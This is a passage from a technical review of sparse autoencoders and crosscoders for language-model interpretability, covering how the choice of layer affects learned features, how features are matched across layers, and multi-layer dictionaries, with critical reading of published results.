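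They also report that steering worked in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But they steered only features for which a language model had produced a valid description, and 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE had none. If steering had failed on all 115, the penalised SAE's success rate would be 8%.

It may also be possible to identify reproducible features from a single SAE. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* combines six statistics from one training run to predict which features are stable. The prediction reached an AUROC of 0.869, meaning that a randomly chosen stable feature scored higher than a randomly chosen feature that was not stable about 87% of the time. Activation frequency alone gave only 0.610, where guessing would give 0.5. This result is for $k = 64$ and a billion training tokens, so a researcher using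 very different settings would still need to train with a second seed to check it.

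## How much does the choice of layer matter?

The comparisons between seeds kept the layer fixed. Moving to another layer changes the activations, so a dictionary may lack a feature because the model doesn't represent that concept at that layer. In that case, training more dictionaries on the same layer would not recover the feature.

A dictionary trained on an early layer may miss a concept because the model hasn't computed it yet. If the model computes at layer 12 that the answer to a question is Paris, a dictionary at layer 8 may have features for France and for capital cities, but not one for the answer. A later layer may also cancel a concept or rewrite it in another direction, so a dictionary from near the end of the model can miss a concept that was easy to find in the middle layers.

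Several layers may also contribute to the same concept. Suppose the MLPs at layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 0.5 along the same direction. After layer 7 the residual stream holds 1.5 in that direction, but each MLP's own output holds only 0.5, which a JumpReLU threshold of 0.8 would set to zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, discuss this as cross-layer superposition and warn that training on each layer separately can give an incomplete picture. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, used a single-layer dictionary to find gaps in training data, but suspect that such features are not enough for reasoning that depends on many layers.

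### Residual stream, attention output or MLP output

A residual-stream dictionary describes everything the model has written to the stream up to a given layer, so a feature found at layer 10 may have been there since layer 3. Dictionaries for attention or MLP outputs describe only what one layer adds. They are better for finding where a concept was written, but they miss anything the layer doesn't change.

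*Llama Scope* (2024) covers all three sites at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It also adds a transcoder for each layer, a related network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Each of the resulting 128 positions has one dictionary of about 32,000 features and another of about 128,000.

Where activations are recorded within a layer also matters. McDougall and colleagues record attention output before the matrix that maps it into the residual stream. Their dictionary's decoder directions are therefore in a different space from those of a residual-stream dictionary, so a cosine between the two would be meaningless.

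McDougall and colleagues found similar FVU at all three sites, but reconstructions of the residual stream raised the model's prediction loss more. This is expected, because replacing the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed up to that layer, while replacing an MLP's output replaces only one of the terms added to the stream. The larger rise in loss therefore doesn't show that the residual-stream dictionary is worse.

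### How researchers choose a layer

Most studies train on one layer, somewhere between the middle of the model and its last quarter. In 2024 Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, describe a layer about three quarters of the way through as standard. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses layer 19 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B for all its SAEs. Li and colleagues use layer 16 of the chat version because, they argue, the middle is easier to reconstruct than earlier layers and still far enough from the output, where activations specialise in predicting the next token.

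Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, makes the choice of layer less pressing for Gemma 3 because it covers every layer at all five model sizes. It offers more settings at four layers, which are 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the way through the model. In the 1-billion-parameter model, these are layers 7, 13, 17 and 22, counting from zero.

| Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16,000 and 256,000 | 10 and 100 |
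| Four selected | 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million (residual stream only) | 10, 50 and 150 |

For the 1-billion-parameter model, the first row alone comes to 26 layers × 3 sites × 4 settings = 312 dictionaries. The suite also includes transcoders, models that span several layers, and versions for the chat models. At the four selected layers, it includes extra seeds for one combination of width and L0, so researchers can check how much two dictionaries differ by chance before comparing layers.

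McDougall and colleagues trained on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pre-training data. They first divided the activations by a fixed number so that their mean squared length was 1, because raw lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Every run used batches of 4,096 activations and a learning rate that reached 0.00007 after 1,000 steps. The sparsity penalty rose to full strength over the first 50,000 steps.

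They also used Matryoshka training, which requires the first features in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest. This tends to put frequently active features first. An aggressive version of the penalty on frequent features eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

Because the sparsity penalty is adjusted toward a target L0, dictionaries at different layers can be compared at roughly equal sparsity. With a fixed penalty weight, L0 could vary from layer to layer. The same training setup may still work better for some layers than others.

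### Cheaper ways to cover every layer

A dictionary 32 times as wide as Llama 3.1 8B's activations has about 1.07 billion weights. Dictionaries for all 32 layers would have 34 billion in total, more than four times as many as the model has.

Much of the effort of training a separate dictionary for each layer is redundant because nearby layers have similar features. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build multi-layer models by pooling features from single-layer dictionaries, they got near-copies of the same concept from different layers. They fixed this by going through the layers in order and skipping later features whose encoder weights closely matched the decoder direction of one they had already chosen.

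Because neighbouring layers are similar, researchers can start training a layer's SAE from its neighbour's trained weights instead of random ones. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), found that this made training converge much faster and often improved the resulting SAE. It worked whether the weights came from the previous layer or the next one.

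If each layer's autoencoder starts from the weights of the one trained on the previous layer, feature 12 at one layer starts out as feature 12 at the next, so differences in random starting weights no longer add noise to comparisons between layers. But some features may stay similar only because training didn't move them far, which would make the layers look more alike than they would with independently trained dictionaries.

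Another option is to train one SAE for each group of similar layers. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used 10 million tokens to measure the average angle between a token's activations at each pair of layers, then repeatedly merged the most similar groups of layers. They chose the smallest number of groups that kept the largest angle within a group, averaged over groups, below about 36 degrees (an angular distance of 0.2). They trained a separate SAE for the last layer because its errors followed a different pattern.

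If recording the activations costs $A$ and training one SAE costs $T$, replacing $L$ SAEs with $G$ saves a fraction

$$1-\frac{A+GT}{A+LT}$$

of the compute. Ghilardi and colleagues tested the method on three Pythia models. Each SAE saw a billion activations, and a grouped SAE drew each of its activations from a random layer in its group. The table compares grouped SAEs with a separate, smaller SAE for every layer at the same total cost. Extra loss is the percentage rise in the model's prediction loss.

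| Model | Groups | Compute saved | FVU, grouped and smaller | Extra loss, grouped and smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 42.5% | 0.108, 0.115 | 6.0%, 7.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 9 | 53.3% | 0.138, 0.146 | 5.9%, 7.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 53.7% | 0.182, 0.188 | 6.4%, 8.1% |

Grouping layers raised FVU by about 0.015 and extra loss by about 0.6 percentage points compared with full-size SAEs for every layer. Automatic descriptions were about equally good. The benefit of choosing groups by angle was less clear, because evenly spaced groups did slightly worse on most measures but added less loss (5.4%) on Pythia-160M.

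Layers in the same group share one dictionary of features, so there is no need to match features between them. Features in different groups still have to be matched, and one that seems to disappear at a group boundary may still be in the model but missing from the next group's dictionary.

### Reconstruction at three depths

Li and colleagues trained SAEs at layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The final reconstruction loss was higher at layer 8 than at the other two layers, so they concluded that early activations are less compressible.

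The difference might also come from how they measured it. Total error is a poor measure of how well the smaller directions are reconstructed when one huge direction dominates the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. If that direction is more dominant at layers 16 and 24, loss relative to total variance could fall without the rest of the activation being any easier to reconstruct. Measuring the error outside the dominant direction at each layer would show whether this is the case.

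Low reconstruction loss was also a poor predictor of usefulness. The dictionaries for layers 16 and 24 both reconstructed activations well, but training data chosen with the layer-16 dictionary led to a toxicity detector that scored 3.46 points higher than the layer-24 one. That gap could be noise, since scores in Li and colleagues' main toxicity experiment varied by about 4.4 points between runs.

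### Removing features at different depths

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model relies on a feature, which reconstruction doesn't show. It studies features for a single word and its variants, because what these features should do is fairly clear. It selects features whose decoder direction points towards one token's input embedding (the vector that represents the token when it enters the model) and much less towards any other token's.

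They then removed each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 short passages and measured the change in that token's logit, the raw score the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. For comparison, they removed random features of similar strength from the same dictionary. The tests covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and dictionary. In 178 of those layers, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing random ones, after correction for the number of tests.

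In the Gemma models, the effect depended on depth. The table gives the average change in the logit for the first and last quarters of the layers. Its last column compares the total disruption to later layers. Cho and colleagues measured this disruption with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to intermediate activations.

| Model and dictionary | First quarter | Last quarter | Later disruption, first quarter relative to last |
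|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 16 times |
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 7 times |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7 times |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 4 times |

Cho and colleagues conclude that early features matter mainly through their effects on later layers, and late features through their direct effect on the output. The claim about early features is weaker than it looks. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, while one in the last quarter has two or three. If the totals add up the disruption at each later layer, this difference alone could explain most of the ratios.

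The second half doesn't hold for Llama 3.1 8B, where the damage peaked at −1.828 at layer 1 and shrank to −0.108 by layer 30. This may be because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B uses two separate matrices. In Gemma, a feature that points towards a token's input embedding also points in the direction that raises its output score, so removing the feature late in the model lowers that score almost directly.

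Cho and colleagues partly tested for this by comparing single-token features with the most similarly aligned features they could find. The single-token features still did significantly more damage in eight of nine tests. But the matches were poor, especially in Llama, where the typical gap in cosine was 0.51. At Llama's layer 1, the comparison features did about 70% as much damage as the single-token ones.

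### Differences that come from the dictionary

Changing only the SAE can alter these results as much as changing the layer. On Gemma 3 1B, the effect was significant at 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope dictionaries and at 18 of 25 with BatchTopK ones. At layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, lowering $k$ from 100 to 25 in TopK dictionaries increased the average damage from −0.036 to −0.152, a factor of about four, which is roughly the size of the depth effect in Gemma 3 1B. JumpReLU dictionaries showed no such trend, with damage close to −0.04 at all three sparsity levels.

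It's not clear which part of the training recipe is responsible. Across 627 pairs of features for the same token, BatchTopK features disrupted later layers more than Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features. In a more controlled comparison of 142 pairs from dictionaries of equal width, removing JumpReLU features did more damage than removing TopK features, so the sparsity rule alone doesn't explain the differences. Width might explain them, since the BatchTopK dictionaries in the first comparison had twice as many features.

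The contrast with Llama Scope is harder to interpret. After Cho and colleagues removed a Llama Scope feature, the token's rank at that layer stayed within twice its original value 96–98% of the time, compared with 62–71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. They attribute the difference to the dictionaries, but they tested Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, so the models could also explain it. Gemma Scope's figure was higher on Gemma 3 1B, at 91%, than on the Gemma 2 models.

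The number of single-token features found in each layer depends on how researchers look for them. Cho and colleagues identified these features by their activations in GPT-2, where 331 of 364 were in the first layer, and by their decoder directions in Gemma 2 2B, where they were spread fairly evenly across layers. The second method accepts at most the top 1% of features at each layer, or about 164 of 16,384, so no layer could have stood out as the first one did in GPT-2.

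### A different layer for each token

*ScopeSAE* replaces the fixed layer with one chosen separately for each token. Zeng and colleagues worked with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has 16 layers, and considered layers 3 to 11. They scored each layer by

$$s_\ell = h_\ell \cdot \nabla_{h_\ell} \log p(\text{next token})$$

where $\nabla_{h_\ell}$ is the gradient, which shows how the log-probability would respond to small changes in the activation $h_\ell$. The score estimates how far the log-probability would fall if the activation were set to zero. This is a rough estimate, because it uses the slope at one point to predict the effect of a very large change. For each token, the SAE trains on the activation from the layer with the highest score.

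Before choosing a layer for each token, Zeng and colleagues subtract the token's average score across layers and divide by the spread, to offset differences in gradient size between layers. But this shifts and rescales all of the token's scores together, so it can't change which layer ranks first, and any bias from gradient size remains.

No layer dominated. Layer 11 was chosen for 17.8% of tokens, layer 3 for 15.4%, and each layer in between for about 8–10%. Layers 3 and 11 are the ends of the allowed range, so a wider range might well have given a different distribution. RouteSAE, an earlier method that learns to choose a layer and reconstruct activations at the same time, chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to its objective, which rewards choosing whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct.

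With 64 active features, replacing activations with ScopeSAE's reconstructions lowered the model's prediction loss by 0.20, while a TopK SAE at layer 11 raised it by 0.10. The improvement remained when the score used the model's own top prediction instead of the true next token, so it doesn't depend on knowing the answer. Zeng and colleagues found that ScopeSAE tends to discard parts of the activation that have little immediate effect on the prediction. Its normalised reconstruction error was nearly twice that of the TopK SAE (0.24 against 0.13). This is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to know what an activation contains, not only which parts help the next prediction.

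ScopeSAE also produced 5,319 features that met the paper's interpretability criteria, compared with 2,916 for the TopK SAE. In a sample of 100 features, 87 had all their strongest examples in one layer. The dictionary therefore resembles several small single-layer dictionaries sharing 16,384 entries, and some of the extra features may come simply from using nine layers instead of one.

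## How are features from different layers matched?

Feature numbers don't correspond between dictionaries trained on different layers, so to follow a concept through a model, researchers must work out which feature at layer 11, if any, matches a given feature at layer 10.

Some methods compare weights, which relies on a concept keeping roughly the same direction from one layer to the next. Others compare when features are active.

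### Matching by weights

SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treats one layer's dictionary as a shuffled copy of another's. It needs no text, only the weights. For decoder directions $u_i$ at one layer and $v_j$ at the other, it looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|u_i - v_{\pi(i)}\|^2$$

Balagansky and colleagues used encoder weights as well, but decoder directions alone worked about equally well. Encoder weights alone worked poorly.

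One matching method first folds each feature's JumpReLU threshold $\theta$ into its weights by dividing the encoder weights by $\theta$ and multiplying the decoder direction by $\theta$. A feature with threshold 5 and activation 10 then has threshold 1, activation 2 and a decoder direction five times as long, so the reconstruction is unchanged. Folding is meant to account for differences in scale between layers, since thresholds rise with depth as activations grow.

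It's not obvious that it can. The squared lengths add up to the same total under every pairing, so only the overlaps matter. If the decoder directions had length 1 before folding, the decoder part of the method maximises

$$\sum_i \theta_i\,\theta'_{\pi(i)}\cos(u_i, v_{\pi(i)})$$

Doubling every threshold at the second layer doubles this sum for every pairing, so the best pairing stays the same. Folding gives more weight to features with high thresholds. The evidence for folding is mixed. A language model judged folded matches to be more similar in meaning than unfolded ones. But Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* that folding had almost no effect on the pairing unless they also matched encoder offsets. Folding did help when they used the pairing to reconstruct the next layer's activations.

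Balagansky and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features per layer, and had GPT-4o mini compare automatic descriptions of matched features. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity fell gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Before layer 10, GPT-4o mini rated almost no pairs as having the same meaning.

Balagansky and colleagues mainly attribute the early failures to uneven sparsity, since L0 ranges from 59 to 141 over layers 0 to 4. Dictionaries with more even L0 gave better reconstructions. However, L0 is already between 68 and 73 at layers 5 to 9, close to its value in later layers, so uneven sparsity doesn't seem to explain the poor matches there. They also suggest that early features may be harder to describe, in which case the judge may have missed some good matches.

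They also tested whether matched features could replace a layer. They encoded the activation at one layer, reordered the features according to the matching, and decoded them with the next layer's dictionary, skipping the computation in between. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage. Very bad matches would have scrambled the activation, so this is some evidence that the matches are good. But passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked at least as well.

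### Linking features that are active together

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared activations instead. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and its 12 residual-stream dictionaries, each with 24,576 features, and compared every pair of features in adjacent layers. They used four measures:

- **Pearson correlation:** how closely the two activations rise and fall together
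- **Jaccard similarity:** the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is
- **Sufficiency:** how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is
- **Necessity:** how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is

They counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by judging whether the descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers.

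Features for panic at layers 0 to 5 form one persistent chain, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. GPT-3.5 described the layer-2 feature as "instances of the word 'panic'" and the layer-4 feature as words related to urgency or crisis, although both activate on nearly the same tokens. A judge who saw only the descriptions could easily reject this match.

Other features become more specialised. One at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related feature at layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. Measuring necessity and sufficiency also shows that some features combine in ways that resemble logic gates. A layer-2 feature for Estonia is almost never active unless two layer-1 features are also active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones.

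A feature that disappears might still be in the model but missing from the next dictionary. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing feature's direction in the next dictionary's reconstruction error and found no sign of it. They suggest that such features split or merge. They looked only along the old direction, so they could not have detected a feature that the model had rewritten in a new one.

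### Tracing where a feature came from

Feature flow, the method of Laptev and colleagues, matches features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors but doesn't require one-to-one matches. It also tries to identify which part of a layer produced each residual-stream feature by finding the most similar feature in each of three other dictionaries: those for the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's MLP output and its attention output.

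| Best match in previous residual stream | Best match in MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | carried over and modified |
| Low | High | created at this layer |
| Low | Low | unexplained |

Repeating this layer by layer gives a flow graph. Laptev and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B. They trained their own attention dictionaries because the published ones describe attention output before it enters the residual stream's space.

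One of their graphs starts from a layer-24 feature for particle physics and works back to layer 0. These are some of its residual-stream features, in the order the model computes them:

| Layer | What the feature responds to, according to its automatic description |
|---|---|
| 0 | neglect or care in family relationships |
| 4 | particle physics and particle interactions |
| 6 | dark matter detection and experiments |
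| 7 | particle physics measurements |
| 11 | particle physics, especially W and Z bosons |
| 16 | metrics from particle physics experiments |
| 17 | gauge bosons and their interactions |
| 24 | particle physics and Standard Model parameters |

The layer-7 feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the layer-6 feature, but 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and classification. Laptev and colleagues think the MLP added the measurement theme to existing physics content. After layer 7, the features stay close to their residual-stream predecessors until layer 17, where the similarity with the previous layer's feature drops to 0.48. The layer-17 feature has a similarity of 0.79 with an MLP feature for gauge theories, and the theme becomes more theoretical.

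Some feature is always the most similar, even if it is unrelated, as the layer-0 feature shows. Laptev and colleagues cut their graphs for steering towards a topic wherever the residual-stream cosine fell below 0.5. That rule would end this chain at layer 17.

They tested whether predecessors matter by removing them and checking whether the later feature switched off. Removing the most similar predecessor worked much better than removing a random one from the top five, so the similarity ranking contains causal information. But in most cases they had to remove all the active predecessors to switch the feature off. On Gemma, the most common category was features with no active predecessor.

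They then used the graphs to steer text away from scientific topics. Intervening on traced features across many layers worked better than using only the ten starting features. GPT-4o mini scored the results on how well they avoided the topic and stayed coherent. All the texts continued the same prompt about theoretical physics. Part of the gain may come from changing more features. When used to promote a topic, multi-layer steering usually made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

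A flow graph can also explain odd results. Strongly activating a Gemma feature that responds to mentions of London tends to produce text about fashion, and the feature's predecessors in the first half of the model respond to fashion.

### Where weights and activations disagree

Decoder similarity and co-activation are, in principle, independent. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never be active together, or a cosine of 0 and always be active together. Their proof concerns dictionaries at the same point in a model, and matching features across layers is harder.

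They also show how both kinds of similarity contribute to a feature's effect. If the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map $J$, the similarity between the effects of removing features $j$ and $k$ is

$$\rho_{jk}\,\cos(J d_j, J d_k)$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ measures how much they are active together and $d_j$ and $d_k$ are their decoder directions. Features that are rarely active together can't have similar effects overall, however similar their directions are. But features with perpendicular directions can, if $J$ maps both directions to the same output.

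The choice of measure greatly affects how persistent features appear. Cho and colleagues used the same GPT-2 dictionaries as Balcells and colleagues, but compared decoder directions. With a loose cosine threshold of 0.3, they found that 60–70% of features persisted in most later transitions, whereas the correlation rule implies only about 20% in the latest layers. Between layers 0 and 1, they found no match for 86.8% of features. Layer 0 is the input to the model's first layer, so the residual stream there contains little beyond the token and its position. Yet the panic feature, among others, has a correlation of at least 0.97 across this step. Some layer-0 features may therefore persist in a new direction, though confirming this would require the cosines for those pairs.

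The correlation threshold of 0.95 is also stricter than it sounds. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when a feature splits cleanly, its activation similarity to each part is the square root of that part's share of the squared activation. Two equal halves each score 0.71. Even a part that keeps 90% scores only 0.949, so a feature that loses a tenth of its activity to a more specific one can count as having disappeared. (They don't subtract the mean activation as Pearson correlation does, but this hardly matters for rare features.)

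*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares the methods directly. Its own method represents each feature by the tokens that activate it most. It takes the model's activations for those tokens at a single reference layer and measures how far one feature's set of activations would have to move to become the other's. The table gives the share of 100 sampled matches that a language model judged similar.

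| Layers compared | SAE Match | Feature flow | Activation-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 residual stream, 5 and 6 | 55.6% | 66.2% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 residual stream, 5 and 11 | 22.2% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 residual stream, 0 and 11 | 10.0% | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP output, 12 and 13 | 17.2% | 20.4% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP output, 12 and 25 | 6.6% | 10.0% | 33.6% |

For neighbouring residual-stream layers, matching features by decoder cosine similarity works almost as well as matching them by activations and takes much less compute. Cosine matching fails on MLP outputs, probably because each MLP writes a separate contribution that need not use the same directions as the previous one. The comparison somewhat favours the activation-based method, since the judge's descriptions also came from the tokens that activate each feature.

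Chaining matches between adjacent layers didn't improve matching between distant ones. Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, 20.0% of feature flow's direct matches were similar, compared with only 7.8% when Cao and colleagues combined matches from adjacent layers. If 66.2% of matches are right at each of six steps, and errors are independent and never cancel, only about 8% of chains are right throughout. Each link in a long flow graph therefore needs checking.

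### Testing matches by intervention

A good match should be able to replace the original feature. Cao and colleagues tested this by substituting matched features into the reconstruction, but the test barely distinguished good matches from bad ones. For layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the loss was 3.775 with their method and 3.785 with a method whose matches were judged similar only 8.6% of the time. If they replaced only the 100 sampled features, most of the reconstruction would have been the same with both methods.

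Two studies tested individual pairs more directly, though not across layers of a language model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used artificial data with known features. One SAE feature had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true feature it was matched to, yet was never active when that feature appeared alone. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether removing a feature has the same effect on the output as removing its match in a second dictionary. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

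Decoder cosine also misses most of the ways one layer's features influence the next. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases where a residual-stream feature at layer 7 of Pythia-160M and an MLP feature at layer 8 jointly predict a residual-stream feature at layer 8. They removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong cases, both predicting features had a decoder cosine with the target below 0.7. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 53.6%.

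One feature can help cause another without representing the same thing, so this isn't an error rate for matching. The bar for a strong effect may also be low. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, a feature active on 0.2% of them at constant strength needs only a 9% change in activation to meet it. High cosine similarity was still informative, since 70.2% of cases where the MLP feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7 showed a strong effect.

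### Training neighbouring dictionaries to correspond

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train each layer's features to predict the next layer's, rather than matching dictionaries after training them. They start at the last layer and work backwards. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" keeps a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech splits into one for what someone said and one for who said it, and a feature for local syntax gradually loses its successor.

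Their control experiment, which is relevant to every method here, used one layer's activation unchanged as the prediction for the next. This explained 32% of the variance in the next layer's feature scores, measured before the sparsity step and averaged over eight models. Ordinary SAEs averaged about 31% and the new method 59%. Much of the apparent correspondence between ordinary dictionaries may therefore reflect how slowly the residual stream changes from layer to layer.

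### Why a feature may have no match

An unmatched feature could have several explanations, and each calls for a different check.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The layer created it | it closely matches a feature in the layer's MLP or attention output, and removing that feature switches it off |
| The model rotated it | an earlier feature has a low cosine with it but nearly identical activations |
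| It split or merged | several features in the other layer each share part of its activity |
| The other dictionary missed it | a second seed at the other layer contains a match |

When a feature splits cleanly, the squared activation similarities should add up to about 1. Absorption is harder to recognise because the specific feature that takes over may also represent other things.

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer with different random seeds also learn some different features, so a low match rate between layers doesn't by itself show that the model changed anything between them. The natural baseline is the match rate between seeds at each layer, measured with the same matching rule.

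## Can one dictionary cover many layers?

A dictionary trained on several layers at once avoids matching features afterwards, but it still needs a rule for what counts as the same feature at two layers. One rule requires a feature to have the same direction at every layer. Another requires it to be active on the same tokens but lets its direction change.

Whether a dictionary's directions are fixed across layers matters when a model rotates a concept from one layer to the next. Suppose a model represents France along (1, 0) at layer 5 and along (0, 1) at layer 6. A dictionary with fixed directions needs two features for France, while a dictionary with a separate direction for each layer needs one. Fixed directions can also merge unrelated concepts. If (1, 0) represents France at layer 5 but past tense at layer 20, one feature covers both.

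### The same direction at every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on residual-stream activations from every layer of a model. Each layer's activation is a separate training example, so one token in a 12-layer model supplies 12 examples. The SAE gets no information about which layer an example came from. Yun and colleagues had fitted one dictionary to several layers in 2021, but they used an iterative search instead of an encoder.

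Most of the tests used TopK SAEs on Pythia models, with 32 active features and 64 features for every dimension of the activations, or 32,768 features for Pythia-70M. Lawson and colleagues standardised the activations and used the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as the reconstruction loss, because activations grow with depth and a plain squared error would have favoured the last layers. Training the shared SAE on a billion tokens took about as much compute as training a separate SAE for every layer, but produced only one set of weights.

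Multi-layer SAEs had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) between 0.081 and 0.106 on five Pythia models, and they performed similarly to single-layer SAEs in direct comparisons on three of those models. Reconstruction was worse on Gemma 2 2B (0.210) and Llama 3.2 3B (0.299).

Lawson and colleagues found that, on any one token, most features were active at a single layer, and that a feature's active layer varied from token to token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream carries information forward.

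A feature's spread across layers was measured by treating its activations over the layers as a probability distribution and taking the variance of the layer number. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 7 on another, equally strongly. The variance is 0 for each token, but 4 when the tokens are pooled. In the trained dictionaries, the variance for a single token was about 1 to 10% of the pooled variance.

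Rotation might explain this, since a concept that changes direction would pass from one feature to another. Lawson and colleagues tested the idea with the tuned lens, a learned transformation for each layer that maps its activations into the final layer's space. Features then stayed active over somewhat more layers per token, but the overall pattern was the same. The test isn't conclusive, because the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final predictions and may not align concepts that matter little for the next token. TopK could also contribute, because a feature that weakens slightly from one layer to the next can drop out of the top 32 even though the model still represents the concept.

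Lawson and colleagues started with a design that joined the activations from all layers into one long vector. They dropped it because each feature would have a single activation for the whole model, leaving nothing to plot across layers. They also doubted that one set of features should describe both early layers, which mostly represent the token itself, and later layers, which represent its context.

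### The same activation at every layer

The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, presented as preliminary work, accepts that restriction. It has an encoder and a decoder for each layer, but only one list of feature activations. With $a^\ell$ for the activation at layer $\ell$,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,a^\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\ell = W^\ell_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^\ell_{\text{dec}}$$

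The crosscoder computes $f$ from all the layers and uses it to reconstruct them all. Each feature has a decoder vector for every layer, and these vectors can differ in length and direction. But their relative lengths are the same for every token, so the crosscoder can't represent a feature that appears at layer 5 on one token and at layer 9 on another.

Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|a^\ell-\hat a^\ell\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \|W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\|$$

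where $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ is feature $i$'s decoder direction at layer $\ell$. Unlike an ordinary SAE, a crosscoder can't fix these directions at length 1, because their lengths show where a feature is present. The penalty therefore multiplies each activation by the lengths, so that halving $f_i$ and doubling its decoder directions gains nothing.

Adding the lengths layer by layer also keeps the loss comparable to that of separate SAEs and makes it easier for layer-specific features to survive training. Take a feature with activation 1 and a decoder direction of length 1 at each of four layers. Its penalty is 4, the same as for four separate single-layer features. If the penalty used the length of all four directions joined into one vector, it would be $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and training would favour features that span layers simply because of their lower penalty. Lindsey and colleagues suggest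 the joined version when neither comparability with separate SAEs nor layer-specific features matter, because it gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active features.

Part of the motivation was cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly represent a feature. Lindsey and colleagues consider it natural because neighbouring layers can behave almost like parallel branches. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it could split one step between two MLPs.

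Crosscoders should also reduce duplication when features persist across layers. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers and combine to form feature 3, which is present at the last three. Separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, with many links between them that only show that a feature persists, while an ideal crosscoder would need three features.

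### Results on an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They normalised each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally, and chose the best number of features for each compute budget.

The crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs when both had the same total number of features, but the SAEs did better with the same compute. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much to match them. Because each crosscoder feature has weights at every layer, training a crosscoder with 10,000 features takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises crosscoders for needing a separate encoder and decoder for every layer.

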